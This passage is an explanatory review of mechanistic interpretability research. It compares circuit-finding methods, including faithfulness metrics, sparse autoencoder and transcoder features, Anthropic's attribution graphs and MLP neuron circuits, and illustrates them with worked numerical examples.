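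The contrast prompt also affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, and a circuit achieves 1.5. If the contrast leaves both names equally likely, the starting point is 0 and faithfulness is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. If the contrast reverses the answer, the starting point is −3 and faithfulness is (1.5 + 3) / 6 = 0.75. A threshold such as 85% is easier to reach with some contrasts than with others.

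The results also depend on the metric. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and removing a unit halves their logit difference from 10 to 5. The unit accounts for half of the preference as measured by logit difference, but the probability of the right answer falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Probability therefore understates a unit's contribution when the model is confident. KL divergence is positive for any change in the predictions, so it cannot distinguish a unit that supports the right answer from one that opposes it. Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference, following Zhang and Nanda, and acknowledge that no choice is perfect.

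MIB allows a partial comparison of replacement values. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when its scores used contrast values and 0.29 when they used mean values. But the test also inserts contrast values, which favours scores that do the same. The test on the model with the known circuit avoids this bias because it only compares edges with that circuit. There, EAP reached an AUROC of 0.73 with contrast values, 0.78 with mean values and 0.77 with Li and Janson's optimal constants. Contrast values may therefore do better on the other models largely because the test uses them too.

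Méloux and colleagues made contrast inputs for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token embeddings at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. Different strengths produced different circuits, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. They recommend repeating an analysis at several strengths and reporting which parts of the circuit persist across them.

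## Scoring neurons or learned features

The circuit benchmarks compare ways of choosing units, but they take the units from the network's design. A circuit of 100 neurons explains little if each neuron responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers score learned features instead. Others reply that neurons did badly in earlier comparisons only because researchers scored the wrong neurons with a weak method.

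### Superposition

Superposition is a common explanation for neurons with several unrelated roles. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons.

Suppose a layer has two units and needs to represent three concepts. It can use three directions 120° apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot product with A's direction is 1, and with B's and C's directions it is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. Later layers can therefore recover any one of the three concepts from two units. If A and B occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and A and B each read as 0.5, half their true strength, so superposition works best when concepts rarely occur together. All three concepts change the first unit's activation, so a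 high score for that unit isn't enough to identify which concept mattered.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations, most of them 0, and rebuilds x from them:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ × vᵢ + b + ε,

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant vector and ε is the error, the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to 0.

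In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for the embeddings and for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. Depending on the layer, between 3 and 215 features were active on average, and reconstruction errors made up 1% to 17% of the variance. Even small errors can hurt the model's predictions. Replacing the residual stream with a reconstruction that captured 96% of its variance raised the model's loss by 0.55.

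Marks and colleagues therefore score the errors as well. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a feature is the gradient with respect to x, projected onto the feature's direction. The first-order estimates are:

- for a feature, (fᵢ on the clean prompt − fᵢ on the contrast prompt) × (vᵢ · gradient)
- for the error, (ε on the clean prompt − ε on the contrast prompt) · gradient

The constant b is the same on both prompts, so it drops out, and the scores add up to the first-order estimate for the whole activation. For example, let the gradient be (1, 2):

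| Part | Direction | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | −1 × 2.2 = −2.2 |
| Error | – | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| Whole activation | – | (2.5, −1) | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |

These estimates were accurate for most features and errors but too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. The main experiments therefore used integrated gradients, with ten points between the contrast and clean activations.

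The task was subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must be singular. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes (features or errors, counted separately at each token position) recovered most of the model's preference for the right verb form, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of it. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit destroyed the behaviour, but doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds.

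The count makes features look better than they are, because one error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits' maximum performance fell severely. It fell less when they removed the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs.

The circuit analysed in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the readable explanation covers only about a fifth of the behaviour. Some of the circuit's features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that follows, and a third group promotes matching verb forms.

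Features were more convincing as a tool for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender alone. Marks and colleagues examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and ablated them. On a balanced test set, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. They gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret essentially none.

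### Anthropic's attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder instead reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

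ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ≤ℓ Σᵢ aᵢ(k) × dᵢ(k→ℓ),

where aᵢ(k) is the activation of feature i in layer k and dᵢ(k→ℓ) is the vector that it writes to layer ℓ. Since one feature can write to many layers, the graph doesn't need a chain of near-copies to carry the same information upwards.

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They then built a separate graph for each prompt:

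1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation sizes and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. At every layer and position, add an error node equal to the true MLP output minus the predicted one.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation sizes at their recorded values.
4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature on every later one.
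5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

The third step makes the direct effects linear by holding the attention patterns and normalisation scales constant. Normally, changing one feature would change these too. When they are constant, a feature's effect on a later feature's input is its activation times a fixed weight. Suppose two features have activations of 4 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3 into a third. Their edges to it are 2 and −0.6. If an error node adds 0.1, the third feature's input is 2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.5.

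Removing the first feature lowers the third feature's input by exactly 2, from 1.5 to −0.5. But the third feature outputs 0 when its input is below a threshold, so its activation falls only from 1.5 to 0. Each edge therefore gives the exact effect on the next feature's input, but effects over several steps can still be nonlinear.

The finished graph contains features, token embeddings, error nodes and output logits. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing backwards stops at them. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand.

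In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for their initials, which promote "DAG".

### Checking the graphs against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. They reversed the sign of a group of features, applied the change to the MLP outputs across a range of layers, and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its first letter, as expected from the graph.

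Addition gave a more detailed test. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the size routes mostly intact. The 8 would fit the model using the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 = 18. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues describe the interventions overall as qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

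Two choices make these tests easier to pass. For each group in the acronym example, the researchers chose the range of layers where suppression lowered the answer's logit most. They also kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions. The graph omits any influence that works by redirecting attention, and fixing the weights blocks that influence during the test, so the test cannot reveal the omission. The word "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with a method that explains attention weights through interactions between features and adds the result to the graphs.

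The larger concern is that the graph describes a replacement model, which may compute the same answer in a different way. Without error nodes, the replacement model built from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy cases. With error nodes, the outputs match exactly, but only because those nodes make up every difference between the two models.

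Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, so the error is 1. If we remove a feature that contributes 3, the graph predicts an output of 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. This assumes the error stays at 1, but in the original model that unexplained part may depend on the information we removed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

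### Pruning before interpretation

Explaining a feature usually means asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it, so the work grows with the number of features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, therefore select the features that matter for a task before explaining any. Their score, feature attribution patching (FAP), adapts attribution patching to cross-layer transcoders. FAP multiplies a feature's change in activation between the clean and contrast prompts by each vector the feature writes, takes the dot product of each result with the gradient at the layer that receives it, and adds up the dot products.

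A variant, FAP-Synergy, looks for features that matter only in combination. For a borderline feature b and a feature c already in the circuit, it computes

synergy = effect of b and c together − effect of b alone − effect of c alone.

If two features have no effect alone but together restore 0.9 of the metric, their synergy is 0.9. If each restores 0.9 alone and the pair also restores 0.9, their synergy is −0.9, which the method counts as 0 so that redundant features keep their original score. This version needs extra forward passes because it tests each borderline feature with eight partners.

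The table shows results for indirect object identification (IOI) with 50 features per prompt. The KL divergence measures how much the pruned replacement model's predictions differ from the original model's, so lower is better.

| Method | KL, Llama-3.2-1B | KL, Gemma-2-2B | Faithfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | Faithfulness, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activations | 1.59 | 1.29 | – | – |
| Patching features in turn | 1.26 | 0.81 | – | – |
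| Relevance patching | 1.32 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Chen and colleagues report that 50 features chosen by FAP-Synergy preserve behaviour as well as 75 chosen by the baselines, and count this as a 33% reduction in interpretation effort. But the limit of 50 applies to each prompt, while the effort depends on how many different features occur over the whole dataset. The effort falls by a third only if that number also falls by a third. The circuits also recover only about a third of the behaviour. With 200 features, faithfulness rises to 0.43 and 0.55, and FAP-Synergy no longer has an advantage over plain FAP.

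### The case for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits, and that two choices had made neuron circuits look large.

The first choice was what to count as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the word for any single dimension of an activation vector, including the vectors that MLP layers write to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead scored the values inside the MLP, after its nonlinearity and before the output weights mix them. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 adds (1, −0.6, 0.8, 0.2) to the output. Preserving that contribution takes one unit inside the MLP but four in the output, or thousands in a real model. Arora and colleagues also point out that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately,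 which makes the network more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. The individual dimensions of the output have no comparable advantage.

They repeated the subject–verb tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 prompt pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. With integrated gradients, circuits of true MLP neurons were about one-hundredth the size of circuits of output dimensions, but somewhat larger than feature circuits.

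The second choice was the attribution method. Replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP) closed the remaining gap and reduced the number of backward passes from ten to one. This version of RelP uses the rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose for models with multiplicative gates, and also holds the attention weights constant.

To measure faithfulness, Arora and colleagues mean-ablated every neuron outside the circuit in the original model. They then compared the resulting logit difference between the two verb forms with that of the full model. They also ablated the circuit to check that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and they describe a circuit on the order of 100 neurons as enough to control the behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. Neurons also did well when scored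 without contrast prompts, and remained competitive with autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models.

These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads keep working and the embeddings still flow through the residual stream. A circuit of residual-stream features must carry everything that passes through the layers it covers, which is harder. The fairest comparison is therefore with features of MLP outputs, and neurons matched those. However, all four tasks use short template sentences about the same point of grammar, so they are a narrow basis for a claim about language models in general.

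The connections between neurons are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested a task with an intermediate step by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, which isn't in the question, and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers had already used attribution graphs to trace how a model answers this kind of question.

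For the Dallas question, RelP found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers had already excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task. From the 257, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups found with transcoders in a different model.

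They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", one of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, changing the strength of a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

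This is good evidence that the model looks up the state before the capital, and that a few neurons can control the second step. It is weaker evidence that the 257 neurons form a readable circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 partly for their descriptions, picked one multiplier per group for the example, and did not report the same intervention on random neurons.

### Comparing the two approaches

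| | Autoencoder features, Marks and colleagues | Transcoder features, Ameisen and colleagues | MLP neurons, Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 19 autoencoders, about 2 billion tokens each, for a 70-million-parameter model | Up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku | None |
| Number of units | Under 100 nodes for most of the behaviour | Often hundreds of nodes per prompt after pruning | About 200 for nearly all of the behaviour |
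| Faithfulness | Depends partly on error nodes | Same next token on 50% of selected prompts without error nodes | Nearly perfect under mean ablation |
| Readability | Average human rating of 62 out of 100 | Labelled and grouped by hand | Automatic descriptions, often vague or misleading |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the numbers of units are only roughly comparable.

Scoring neurons clearly takes less preparation, because they are available immediately, while a new model, or a new stage in one model's training, needs new autoencoders or transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues reply that their transcoders make circuits compact and readable enough to justify the effort of training them. Researchers can also share tools and trained transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open models,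 and Chen and colleagues used transcoders that others had already trained. But Ameisen and colleagues also say that their procedure can produce useful results with MLP neurons in place of transcoders. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues never reported how neurons and transcoders compare for the graphs themselves.

Neurons have no reconstruction error, so a neuron circuit needs no error nodes. Using neurons does not solve the attention problem, because RelP also holds the attention weights constant when it computes scores, so a neuron that matters only because it redirects attention would score 0. The faithfulness test is stricter than the one for attribution graphs, though, because the original model recomputes its attention after the ablation, so a circuit that lacked such neurons could fail.

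The evidence on readability favors features. Machine learning researchers gave the features in one of Marks and colleagues' agreement circuits an average interpretability rating of 62.3 out of 100, against 30.2 for neurons. But the "neurons" were again dimensions of output vectors, and there was little reason to expect those to be readable. The failed attempt to edit the biography classifier with neurons has the same problem.

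True MLP neurons can be readable when researchers look at their scores on a specific task. Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 10,000 addition problems and found some whose scores identified each possible last digit of the sum. One of them, number 10436 in layer 28, has high scores almost only when the sum ends in 7. Its automatic description mentions years and US presidents, so somebody relying on the description would have missed the neuron's clear role in addition.

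That example also supports the best argument for scoring learned features instead. If a neuron has one role in addition problems and another in texts about presidents, ablating it to change how the model adds may also disturb how it handles those texts. Finding a small circuit for one task does not rule out superposition. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe them.

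The best reply from those who favor neurons is that learned features have similar faults. An autoencoder may split one concept into several features, or leave a general feature inactive where a more specific one has taken over its role. Features also don't guarantee a stable circuit, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the features in a circuit varied between prompts much as neurons did. Repeating the biography experiment with MLP neurons chosen by RelP would test the disagreement more directly than counting units again, because the researcher must know what each unit does before removing it.
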